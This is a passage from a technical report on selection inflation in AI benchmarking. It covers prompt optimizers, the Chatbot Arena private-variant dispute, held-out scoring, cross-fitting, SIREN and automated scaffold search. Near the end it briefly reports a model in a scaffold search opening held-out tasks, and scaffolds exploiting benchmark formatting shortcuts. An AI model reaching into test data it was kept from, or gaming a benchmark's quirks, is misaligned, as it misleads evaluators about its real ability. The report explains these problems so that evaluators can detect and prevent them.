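Inflation of the winner's score explains only part of the difference between reported and real gains. With 16 questions, GEPA overstated its gain on TREC by 19.6 points. Its final score was 14.1 points too high, and the other 5.5 points arose because the starting instruction happened to do badly on those questions. The figures are for the scores that the optimizers use internally, whereas GEPA's published results come from separate test sets. The study found that even 64 fresh questions removed the average bias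 from the self-improvement loops' reported gains.

A longer GEPA search, with more than twice as many evaluations, produced more bias than its number of candidates implied. With 16 validation questions, it accumulated 91 candidate programs. From that number and the candidates' disagreements, the formula for a single selection predicted overstatements of 14.1 points on TREC and 12.6 on Banking77, but the observed values were 26.5 and 18.8. GEPA had already used the validation scores to decide which candidates to develop further, so selection had shaped the pool before the final choice. MIPROv2 chose from a fixed set of instructions, and its observed overstatements with 16 questions were 5.5 and 6.6 points, below the predicted 9.0 and 7.7.

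## Private variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

In April 2025, a group of researchers accused Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes, of letting a few large companies test many variants and publish the best score. University researchers launched the site in 2023, and it was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Most of the variants in this dispute were separately trained versions of a model, while the earlier examples involved different ways of running one fixed model, but luck inflates the highest score in the same way in both cases.

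### From votes to ratings

A visitor to the site types a prompt and sees answers from two models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, for a tie or for "both are bad". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the site chooses the two models and hides their names until after the vote, so visitors can't judge a model by its reputation.

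Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical method that gives each AI model one rating and predicts votes from the difference between two ratings. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B on Arena's scale, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings mean each model has an even chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes. Arena's software calculates the ratings by finding the set that makes the recorded votes most probable.

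Suppose A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against B, B wins 640 of 1,000 against C, and there are no ties. A's odds against B are 640 to 360, or 1.78 to 1, which corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.78) = 100 points. B is also 100 points above C, so A is 200 points above C. The formula therefore predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if the two never met.

Voters tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models by the same method, Arena's default leaderboard has adjusted for these differences in style since May 2025.

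A single rating per model is only an approximation. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predict. They attribute this to voters judging near-copies on the few details that differ. Arena's rules require at least one publicly available model in every battle, so a developer can't compare two unreleased versions directly. The developer has to compare their ratings, each of which has its own random error.

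### Testing under code names

Before a release, a developer can give Arena several versions of a model under code names such as "kronus" or "goose". Visitors who vote on these versions aren't told who made them, even afterward. Arena then tells the developer how each version scored. The developer releases one version, and the public never sees ratings for the others.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to find out how often this happened. Several of them worked at Cohere, a Canadian company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They noticed one of these models appeared in fewer battles than they expected and asked Arena about it in November 2024. In the discussions that followed, they learned that some companies were testing several private versions at once.

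From January to March 2025, the researchers ran a program that collected about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all. It asked each model to identify itself and recorded the reply with the model's code name. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the program should not have affected the ratings.

On the main leaderboard, the researchers attributed 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon, 2 each to OpenAI and Nvidia, and 1 each to four other companies. Cohere had four, which the researchers had submitted for their own experiments. They found none from academic laboratories. They found 16 more from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that process images, bringing Meta's total to 43.

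These counts depend on what the models replied when asked about their identity. The researchers could not identify 14 of the private models. Seven of Meta's 27 were identified from four or fewer replies each, in which the model called itself Llama, the name of Meta's model family. Other companies also build on Llama, and two of Nvidia's private models called themselves "Llama Nemotron", so Meta's true number could be somewhat lower. It could also be higher, since the program collected only a small sample of battles. Arena did not dispute the count in its published reply.

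The researchers suspected that private testing began before the period their data covered. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and a different Google model took the lead on November 21. They considered it unlikely that one company could top the leaderboard twice in a week without testing several versions in parallel. This is weak evidence, because a company could also finish two models within a week of each other.

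*The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The abstract of that version describes one unnamed provider that tested 27 private variants before releasing a model that took second place.

### The simulated gain

Singh and colleagues proved that taking the maximum biases ratings upwards too. They then simulated a developer whose versions have an average true rating of 1,200 and measured how the best observed rating rises with the number of versions tested.

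Published figures for this rise vary. The Decoder, a news site, covered the first version of the paper and reported a gain of around 100 points from ten entries. In the second version, from May 2025, a summary box also gives about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. The abstract of the NeurIPS version gives no figure.

One simulation could not have produced both numbers, because 20 variants should gain more than ten. Dividing each gain by the matching value of k(N) gives the standard deviation the observed ratings must have had, which is 65 points for a gain of 100 from ten variants and 27 points for a gain of 50 from 20. The smaller gain fits better with the second version's appendix, which describes the simulation and uses a spread of 20 points in its worked example.

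A second simulation compared two families of models. The family with the lower average rating ranked higher when its developer tested several versions and published the best, while the other developer submitted only one.

### Two tests on the live site

The researchers also submitted private versions of Cohere's image-reading models to Arena. In one test they entered the same *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a trained model, twice under different names. In the other they entered two different checkpoints of a larger model, both candidates for release based on internal tests. The brackets in the table give each rating's confidence interval.

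| Test | Lower rating | Higher rating | Gap | Models in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, identical checkpoints | 1052 (+21/−22) | 1069 (+19/−23) | 17 | 4 |
| Aya-Vision-32B, different checkpoints | 1059 (+18/−23) | 1097 (+29/−25) | 38 | 9 |

The 17-point gap between identical checkpoints must be luck. If the intervals are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical checkpoints would differ by 12 points on average. A gap of 17 points or more would occur about a quarter of the time. With only two entries, a developer who published the higher rating would overstate the model's true rating by six points on average.

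The 38-point gap is harder to attribute to luck, because two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap at least that large only about 3% of the time. But the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 72 points. This one pair therefore shows that candidates for release can differ in true rating, but not how much they usually differ.

### Arena's reply

Arena published a reply that disputed most of the paper's claims. Its main objection to the simulation was that the researchers had drawn ratings from normal distributions with an arbitrary variance. The highest of many draws tends to rise with the variance, so this choice determined the size of the gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, adds that the simulation did not use the Bradley-Terry model. In the second version of the paper, the researchers describe simulating battles and fitting ratings with that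 model, but the gain still depends mainly on how much they assumed the versions differ.

Arena also argued that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. In its technical note, Arena distinguishes real differences between versions, which it considers harmless, from luck due to a limited number of votes. To measure the effect of luck, Arena ran its own simulation of identical models, starting from real Arena data. After 50 tests and 3,000 votes, the best rating was about 11 points too high. Arena said this bias shrinks toward zero as new visitors vote.

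Arena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical checkpoints overlapped and that the gap between their ratings was within the expected statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the higher of two ratings benefits from that noise.

The researchers had described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena answered that it had published its policy on unreleased models on March 1, 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for. It also pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

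### Is 11 points about right?

Arena's estimate of the luck can be checked with the formula for the best of several equal variants. The win rate of a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near even odds, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 6.9 rating points. The standard error of the rating is therefore

e ≈ 347/√n

Singh and colleagues derive the same formula in an appendix. The table shows e multiplied by k(27) = 2.00 and by k(50) = 2.25.

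| Votes per variant | Standard error | Inflation, best of 27 | Inflation, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 22 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 7.8 | 16 | 17 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 7 | 8 |

For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the formula gives 14 points. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 because they use √(2 ln N) instead of k(N). The two sides' estimates of the amount of luck differ by less than seven points, and the better estimate lies between them.

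Ties might explain why Arena's simulation produced a slightly lower number. If a tie counts as half a win for each model, the results vary less than they would with only wins and losses. With 35% ties, for example, the standard error would fall from 6.3 to 5.1 points and the inflation would fall to 11.5.

Arena's figure assumes that every variant has at least 3,000 votes. The same reply describes an earlier practice of announcing ratings after 2,000 votes, and Arena's April 2026 policy sets the minimum at 1,000. With 1,000 votes each, the best-scoring of 50 equally good variants would be rated about 25 points too high.

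Each variant on Arena gets its own prompts and voters, so similarity between variants doesn't reduce the bias as it does on a benchmark. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) fitted ratings to 135,632 public Arena votes and estimated the correlation between the errors of models from the same company. Across five pairs of models, the correlations ranged from −0.05 to −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero after accounting for the fitting method. The effective number of variants on Arena is therefore close to the number tested.

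A model with a 14-point lead would win only 52% of votes instead of 50%. But many models have nearly the same rating, so an inflation of that size can move one past several others. In the test with identical checkpoints, four models fell within a gap of 17 points.

Yang and Chen found that most neighbouring models near the top of their fitted ranking were within 1.4 standard errors of each other. The first-placed model led by 2.47 standard errors, more than the 1.64 needed to pass an ordinary one-sided test. If its developer had picked it from 27 private variants, the threshold would be about 2.7 and the lead would not be statistically significant. Arena's official ranks account for some of this uncertainty, because a model's rank depends on how many other models' confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, but those intervals don't include the effect of private selection.

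Arena is right that new votes reduce the bias, because they weren't used to choose the winner. How quickly the bias shrinks depends on whether the private votes stay in the rating. If the released variant keeps its 3,000 private votes and gets 2,000 new ones, three fifths of the inflation remains, or between 8 and 9 of the original 14 points. After 27,000 new votes, only 1.4 points remain. If Arena discarded the private votes at release, the inflation would disappear immediately, but the rating would be imprecise until enough new votes arrived.

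### Luck and real differences

Arena's 11-point figure reflects only luck, because Arena simulated identical models. The researchers' figures of 50 or 100 points measure how far the best variant's observed rating exceeds the average variant's true rating, so they also include real differences in quality.

The formula from earlier separates the two parts. The table shows the best of 50 variants for three assumed spreads of true ratings.

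| Spread of true ratings | Votes per variant | Lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 47 | 43 | 4 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 33 | 15 | 18 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 51 | 39 | 12 |

Singh and colleagues use a spread of 20 points in their example. At that spread, with 3,000 votes per variant, more than 90% of the winner's lead is real. In their appendix, they call the whole lead a bias and point out that it doesn't vanish with more votes. Under the definition of selection inflation used here, only the four points due to luck are bias, and those vanish with more votes. The other 43 points are a real advantage among Arena's visitors, which the released model would keep however many people voted.

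Arena is therefore right that the simulation overstates the error in the winner's rating. But the real part of the lead supports a different complaint, that developers had unequal chances to test many versions and pick the best. Two developers might have versions with the same average true rating and the same spread of 20 points. Suppose one tests 50 versions on Arena and releases the best, while the other releases one at random without test results. The first developer's model will have a true rating 43 points higher on average, enough to win 56% of votes against the other's, even though neither developer is better at training models.

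Only developers who knew about private testing and had many versions ready could make this search. They keep that advantage if some developers didn't know about the option, even though Arena said everyone was welcome to submit variants. A small laboratory may also have only one or two versions to test. The site has too few visitors to offer 50 tests to every developer. In a statement reported by The Decoder, Arena's team wrote that it was trying to satisfy all requests "within our capacity".

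A reader choosing between the two released models doesn't need to know why one is better. The search over private variants matters more to someone who uses the leaderboard to judge which company has made more progress in training.

### Better on Arena or better in general

Even a real advantage with Arena's voters and prompts may not carry over to other uses. Private testing can also give a developer data for further training, because Arena shares conversations from the tests. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data collected on the site.

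One experiment tested how much Arena data could help by training models on different mixtures of Arena conversations and other examples, keeping the total amount of training fixed. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited.

Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by an AI judge rather than by human votes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many points a developer would gain on the live leaderboard. It does suggest that training on Arena conversations can improve a model's answers to Arena-style prompts much more than its other abilities. New votes would not remove this advantage, because new visitors would ask similar questions.

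### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, shortly after the private tests that the researchers had observed. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that had ranked high on Arena differed from the one Meta released for general use. After users complained, Meta acknowledged that it had deployed a chatbot optimised for the benchmark. The Decoder reports that the ordinary Maverick model did significantly worse when Meta submitted it.

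This was a different problem from selection inflation. If the optimised version's true rating was well above the ordinary model's, more votes would only have confirmed the high rating. Even with no luck involved, that rating would still have misled readers, because they could download only the ordinary model.

Luck may also have raised the optimised version's rating. If Meta chose it from 27 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each, its rating would have been about 13 points too high on average. If the versions differed in quality, the inflation would have been smaller. Meta hasn't published the private ratings, so outsiders can't calculate the actual amount. Yang and Chen placed the experimental version in the top ten of their own fitted ranking, but its lead over the model it was compared with was only one standard error, which is too small to be reliable even before correcting for private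 testing.

### The policy in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, allows all developers to test multiple variants before a release, subject to the system's constraints. Arena gives each unreleased variant an anonymous label and collects at least 1,000 votes, unless the developer withdraws the variant earlier. It then shares the results privately with the developer and removes the variant from the site. Developers cannot withdraw a public model once testing begins, and Arena completes the test and publishes the rating.

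When a developer releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the model's rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, Arena had planned a similar label for models whose developers tested more than ten variants in parallel, and it would have removed the label after 2,000 new votes. The 2026 rule covers every model with private votes, however many variants the developer tested, but it doesn't specify how many new votes are enough or whether the private votes remain in the rating afterwards.

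Other rules address the problem that arose with Llama 4. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use, with one exception. A developer can have a rating listed shortly before release if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

The April policy also allows the developer of a public model to choose its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Someone who uses the model with a different system prompt is using a different variant, and may not get the results that earned the rating. The policy doesn't require the developer to publish the prompt. An undated and apparently later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits the sentence about system prompts. It also limits the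 leaderboard to models that are available worldwide and come from their original developers, but leaves the rules on private variants and preliminary ratings essentially unchanged.

Neither version of Arena's policy requires disclosure of how many variants a developer tested, how they scored or how many it withdrew. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the ratings of all tested variants permanently and to set a public limit on testing, for example three variants at a time per developer. The policies include neither proposal. Arena does release its rating software and some of its votes, but the researchers found that the public data they used left out private battles. Outsiders can therefore recalculate a released model's rating, but they can't tell whether the model was the developer's only entry or the best of many.

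Arena now earns money from the developers it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI companies and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, June 2026) reported that revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million. Arena's chief executive described the income as usage-based rather than as recurring subscriptions. These sales give Arena a financial reason to keep large developers satisfied, just as Cohere had a competitive reason to object to those developers' advantages. The calculations of luck above don't depend on either company's motives, but they use the number of private variants, which has to come from Arena or the developers.

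## Scoring the chosen variant on fresh tasks

An evaluator can remove the luck from a benchmark winner's score by running the chosen variant once on held-out tasks. New votes on Arena have the same effect.

### Why one fresh score is unbiased

Suppose the selection set leads an evaluator to choose variant *j*. The held-out tasks had no influence on that choice, so for variant j they are an ordinary random sample:

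E[held-out score of j, given that j was chosen] = true score of j

This formula doesn't depend on the number of variants tried. In the opening example, the best of 20 prompts scored about 69% on the first 100 questions. On another 100 questions it would average 60%, and so would the best of 10,000 equally good prompts. The ordinary 95% confidence interval works again because the evaluator fixed the variant before seeing any of the new answers.

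A held-out score corrects the estimate of the chosen variant's performance, but it doesn't correct a bad choice of variant. An evaluator who picked a mediocre variant because of a lucky result will get an accurate score for that mediocre variant.

Automated scaffold searches now often use this design. *HarnessFlow* (2026) splits each benchmark once at random into tasks for the search and tasks for the final score. For SWE-bench Verified, for example, it uses 100 tasks for the search and 200 for the score. At 60% accuracy, a score on 200 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 points, so an unbiased score can still be several points from the true accuracy.

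### How a held-out set stops being held out

The formula applies when the evaluator scores a single variant once on the held-out tasks. If the evaluator runs several finalists on those tasks and reports the best, the tasks become a second selection set. With 250 held-out tasks and equally good finalists at 60% accuracy, the better of two scores is 1.7 points too high on average, and the best of five is 3.6 points too high. These figures assume that the finalists' errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.8, they fall to 0.8 and 1.6 points.

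Choosing another variant after a poor held-out score causes the same bias less obviously. Suppose every variant has a true score of 60%, and the evaluator tests variants one at a time on the same 250 held-out tasks until one scores at least 60%. If errors are independent, that passing score averages 62.5%. The evaluator ran each variant only once and never picked the higher of two scores, but stopping only at a passing score favoured lucky results. After a disappointing score, an evaluator can either report it or find new held-out tasks before choosing again.

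Held-out scores are also inflated when some held-out tasks are copies of selection tasks. If the best of 20 equally good prompts is chosen on 250 tasks with independent errors, its selection score is inflated by 5.8 points. If a tenth of the held-out tasks are exact copies of selection tasks, the same inflation applies to that tenth, and the held-out score is about 0.6 points too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* reports such copies in its own data. The questions were split by identification number, but 12 question texts in one benchmark appeared on both sides of the split. At most two of the 600 held-out questions were affected in any run, and removing all 12 did not change the main conclusions.

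Near copies are harder to find than exact ones. An instruction that happens to help with one task may also help with another if both are bugs in the same software project or questions about the same document. Putting each project or document entirely on one side of the split keeps such pairs together.

A random split also leaves the held-out tasks in the same format as the rest of the benchmark, and a search can exploit that format. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of questions about US Treasury documents. In those documents, a table follows 95.2% of the lines that state a unit such as millions, so a scaffold could learn to look for units just above tables. That trick would work equally well on held-out questions but might fail on documents laid out differently.

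To test for such shortcuts, they changed the formatting of programming tasks but not the tasks themselves. On 21 held-out tasks, a scaffold tuned by an existing automated method had scored 8.57 percentage points higher than the original scaffold. After the formatting changes, its gain was 3.81 points. These gains match 9 and 4 extra successes in 105 attempts, so noise could explain part of the drop. Even if the whole drop was real, the first held-out score was a fair estimate for tasks in the original format and was not inflated by selection. The only mistake would be to expect the same gain in another format.

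### Splitting 500 tasks in half

Holding tasks out leaves fewer for choosing the variant and fewer for scoring it. Suppose an evaluator has 500 tasks and uses 250 to choose the variant and the other 250 to score it. At 60% accuracy, the final score has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a score on all 500.

The smaller selection set also makes wrong choices more likely. If two prompts' true scores differ by three points and their grades differ on about 10% of tasks, the worse prompt wins about 6% of the time on 250 tasks and about 1.5% of the time on 500. If the true difference is only one point, the worse prompt wins 31% of the time on 250 tasks and 24% on 500. Most of the extra mistakes therefore occur when the prompts are close, so choosing the worse one lowers the true score only slightly.

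The table applies the earlier formulas to 20 variants with an average true score of 60%. The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) error, which combines bias and random scatter, for an evaluator who uses all 500 tasks both to choose a variant and to score it.

| Spread of true scores | Correlation of errors | Accuracy lost by choosing on 250 tasks | Inflation without a split | Typical error without a split |
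|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 3 points | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 points | 0 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 0.7 points | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The split lowers true accuracy by at most 0.6 points in these cases. The held-out score is unbiased, but its typical error is 3.1 points in every row, so the inflated score is usually closer to the true accuracy when the variants' errors are strongly correlated.

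The split is still worth making if the evaluator wants to compare the score with a rival's or average it with others. Averaging over ten benchmarks partly cancels random errors of 3.1 points, but it doesn't reduce an inflation of 1.5 points on each.

The held-out run takes little computation because it includes only the winning variant. Running 20 prompts on 250 tasks takes 5,000 answers, and running the winner on the 250 held-out tasks adds 250 more, or 5%. Holding tasks out is mainly a problem when good tasks are scarce.

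### Repeated splits and cross-fitting

An evaluator with few tasks can use each of them for both purposes, as long as no task helps to choose the variant that it scores. In *cross-fitting*, the evaluator divides the tasks into halves A and B and then

1. picks the best variant on A and scores it on B,
2. picks the best variant on B and scores it on A,
3. averages the two scores.

With 20 equally good prompts, 500 tasks and independent errors, the average has a standard error of about 2.4 points instead of 3.1. A common extension is to split the tasks into five parts, choose a prompt on four and score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for scoring.

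The search may select different variants on the two halves. In the earlier table of five variants, it might select C, whose true score is 64%, on half A and D, whose true score is 66%, on half B. The cross-fitted score would then estimate their average, 65%, rather than the true score of either variant. This score is an answer to the operational question from the start of the report, for a search that has 250 tasks.

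If the evaluator then picks a final variant using all 500 tasks, that variant's true accuracy will usually be slightly higher than the estimate, by 0.1 to 0.6 points on average in the cases in the table. Measuring the accuracy of one named prompt still requires held-out tasks for that prompt.

The evaluator can also repeat the random split many times and average the results. This removes the luck of how the tasks were divided, but not the luck of which 500 tasks the evaluator had. Because every split uses the same tasks, the results are not independent, and the variation among them is a poor measure of the average's uncertainty.

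All of this assumes a fixed list of variants. If a program writes new prompts in response to scores, it must run again from the beginning within each split. Otherwise, the tasks used to score a prompt may have influenced how the program wrote it.

### SIREN

Repeating an expensive search in every split is often impractical. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called SIREN that needs only one search. It works in five steps:

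1. A tuning program searches for prompts on its own pool of questions and produces a shortlist, which then stays fixed.
2. The evaluator takes a separate pool of questions and divides it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Each prompt gets a weight based on its score on the scoring half, with higher weights for higher scores.
4. The evaluator uses these weights to average the prompts' scores on the held-out half.
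5. The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 4 for ten random divisions and averages the results.

A *bootstrap* gives a confidence interval by recalculating the result many times with random weights on the questions. It accounts for each question's effect on the result through both the held-out scores and the prompts' weights.

The researchers tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, using the eleven models mentioned earlier. They used two tuning methods, random search and DSPy (a library for optimising prompts automatically), each with four search budgets, for 176 cases in total. In each case, they compared several ways of reporting the result with a reference value from many more random splits of the same answers. The table shows the average difference from that reference, in percentage points. The second reporting method picks the single best prompt on one half, scores it on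 the other, and averages over ten splits.

| Subject and tuning method | Winner's score on all questions | Winner's score on held-out halves | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

SIREN appears far more accurate than reporting the winner's score, but the comparison depends on the reference, which uses SIREN's own weights. Prompt *k*, with score s_k on a scale from 0 to 1, gets a weight proportional to

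exp(s_k / τ)

where τ is a setting called the temperature. These experiments set τ to 1. Two prompts that score 0.30 and 0.35 then get weights of 0.49 and 0.51, although a five-point lead would normally settle the choice. For a shortlist whose scores have a standard deviation of five points, the weighted average is only about a quarter of a point above the plain average. The reference is therefore close to the score of a prompt picked at random from the shortlist.

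Measured against that reference, part of the winner's "bias" is a real advantage over the average prompt. Scores on the held-out halves contain no selection luck, but they still exceed the reference by 1.04 points on average over the four rows, compared with 1.85 points for the winner's score. So roughly 1.04 points, more than half of the apparent bias, are a real advantage. The remaining 0.8 points are mostly luck, plus a small loss because choosing a prompt using half the questions works less well than using all of them.

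The reference also affects the comparison with the default prompt. Measured against it, the winner's score was right about whether tuning beat the default in 109 of 176 cases, and SIREN was right in 167. But the reference is based on whether an almost average prompt from the shortlist beats the default, and an evaluator who plans to use the best prompt needs to know whether that prompt does.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues instead compare each method with its own target, and the difference almost disappears. The winner's score has an average absolute error of 0.22 points and SIREN has 0.24, and each gets the direction right in 165 cases.

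That second comparison makes the winner's score look more accurate than it is. It treats the recorded answers as the whole population of questions and draws new samples from them. The winner already has the highest average in those records, so no prompt chosen from a new sample can exceed it, and the measured error can never be negative. The comparison counts any luck in the original records as real ability, so the 0.22 points don't estimate the full selection inflation.

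A simulation with equally good variants avoids both problems, because every way of weighting them has the same true score. With 50 variants and 500 questions, the winner's score was 4.29 points too high on average, and its ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 49.3% of the time. Every interval that missed was too high. SIREN's bootstrap intervals contained the true score 94.4% of the time, which is good evidence that the method works for the quantity it targets.

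A lower temperature would bring that target closer to the winner. At τ = 0.01, a prompt with a five-point lead over one rival gets more than 99% of the weight. But always taking the top scorer can reduce coverage when prompts are nearly tied. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, coverage fell to 89.8% with that approach but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with smooth weights.

They also checked how closely one search represents the whole tuning process by rerunning a tuning program on five fresh samples of law questions, with two random seeds each. The returned prompts averaged 35.2% on separate questions, and SIREN's single-run estimate was 35.0%. The agreement is encouraging but imprecise, since the 95% interval for the difference between the single run's weighted shortlist and the returned prompts ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points.

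### A check with 64 fresh questions

A much simpler check works for the self-improvement loops described earlier. The researchers who ran them scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop never used for selection. This took 128 answers, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection questions needs to score its rewrites.

The check removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, but that is still as large as many of the gains it was supposed to measure. A single check on 64 questions can expose a false gain of 20 points but can't distinguish a real gain of three points from none. The researchers estimate that this would take a few hundred questions.

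Fresh questions were less useful for deciding which rewrites the loop should accept. One rule chose the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions in the full set, loops using this rule ended 1.6 points below loops that accepted any apparent improvement (standard error 1.2 points). Each half had only eight questions, which made the confirmation very noisy and left half as many questions for choosing a rewrite.

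### More variants or more questions

When the evaluator can collect only a limited number of answers, they must also decide how to divide the search between variants and questions. Testing more variants raises the chance of including a very good one, but leaves fewer questions per variant for identifying it.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* derives the best way to divide the budget between questions and prompts for its three classification tasks. Where accuracy was already near its ceiling, nearly the whole budget should go to questions. On a task with more room for improvement, trying more prompts continued to help, even though the prompts were very similar.

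The formula for the real part of the winner's lead gives the same pattern. The table extends the earlier comparison of two ways to use 2,000 answers, under the same assumptions. It shows how far the winner's true score exceeds the average variant's.

| Variants × questions | Spread of 0.7 points | Spread of 3 points | Spread of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 400 | 0.22 | 2.7 | 11.3 |
| 10 × 200 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
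| 20 × 100 | 0.19 | 2.9 | 16.8 |
| 50 × 40 | 0.14 | 2.4 | 17.8 |
| 100 × 20 | 0.11 | 2.0 | 16.9 |

With a spread of 10 points, the best of these divisions is 50 variants on 40 questions. With a spread of 0.7 points, the smallest search does best but gains only a fifth of a point, so an evaluator would do better to pick a sensible prompt and spend the budget on measuring it accurately.

A wide search leaves few questions per variant, which makes a final held-out run more important. Setting aside 400 of the 2,000 answers for that run would weaken the search slightly but give the winner a score with a standard error of about 2.4 points.

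### Evolved scaffolds on unseen tasks

Held-out tasks are especially important in automated scaffold search, where a language model reads the records of failed runs and rewrites the scaffold's code. Those records give the search much more information about the selection tasks than scores alone would. Wang, Zhu and colleagues objected in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (July 2026) that earlier studies had used the same tasks for the search and for the reported results.

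One such method was tested on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The program rewrote the scaffold using 45 of the tasks. Another 10 were used to choose which version to keep, and the remaining 34 to compute the final score.

| Model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |

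The average gain was zero. Each score averages two runs on 34 tasks, so each of the two non-zero differences is about one attempt out of 68. With so few tasks, the experiment could also have missed a real gain of several points. The choice among versions was even less reliable, because a score on 10 tasks has a standard error of about 15 points.

Wang and colleagues contrast this result with the improvements they saw when the search and the final score used the same tasks, and conclude that the method severely overfits. When the search had access to test results on all 89 tasks, the evolved scaffolds solved 69.7% of them in a single attempt, and the original solved 67.6%. A drop from that 2.1-point gain to zero could easily be noise, so their figures support a milder conclusion.

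The larger improvements came from extra attempts. The evolution runs reached 79.0% when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed. The original scaffold, run five times and scored the same way, reached 82.0%, so the 79.0% is not evidence of a better scaffold.

Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) describes a search whose gains did carry over. The company ran the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the Legal Agent Benchmark, where agents read case files and draft legal documents, and a second AI model grades each document against a long list of criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed changes to the scaffold one at a time, and a fixed program tested each one on 24 tasks, with three attempts per task.

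| Tasks | Criteria met, original scaffold | Criteria met, final scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 selection tasks | 63.1% | 83.3% | 20.2 points |
| 100 held-out tasks | 63.4% | 80.1% | 16.7 points |

About five sixths of the gain remained on the held-out tasks. The loss of the other 3.5 points may not be due entirely to selection inflation, because the held-out set deliberately included some of the benchmark's hardest cases. The share of held-out tasks on which every criterion was met rose only from 0% to 5%.

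The gain carried over because the original scaffold had faults that affected many tasks. The model often wrote a sound analysis but saved it under the wrong name or in the wrong folder, where the marking program couldn't find it. One change that put finished documents in the right place raised the selection score from 72.8% to 79.2%. It works on any task with the same file requirements, but it doesn't improve the legal reasoning.

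Two rules limited the influence of luck. The first kept a change only if it raised a combined score by at least one point, slightly more than the 0.8 points of noise that Hugging Face estimated for an average of three attempts. This is a weak filter over 22 tested versions, since the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, but a stricter margin of three points had rejected improvements that the company considered real. The second rule discarded any round in which the proposing model had opened the held-out tasks.

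*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI benchmark that measures how well AI models improve scaffolds, makes that kind of leak much harder. The model under test works on a computer that doesn't contain the held-out tasks. It gets detailed results on one set of tasks and only the average score on a second. When it submits a final scaffold, a separate server runs it on the held-out tasks, three times each.

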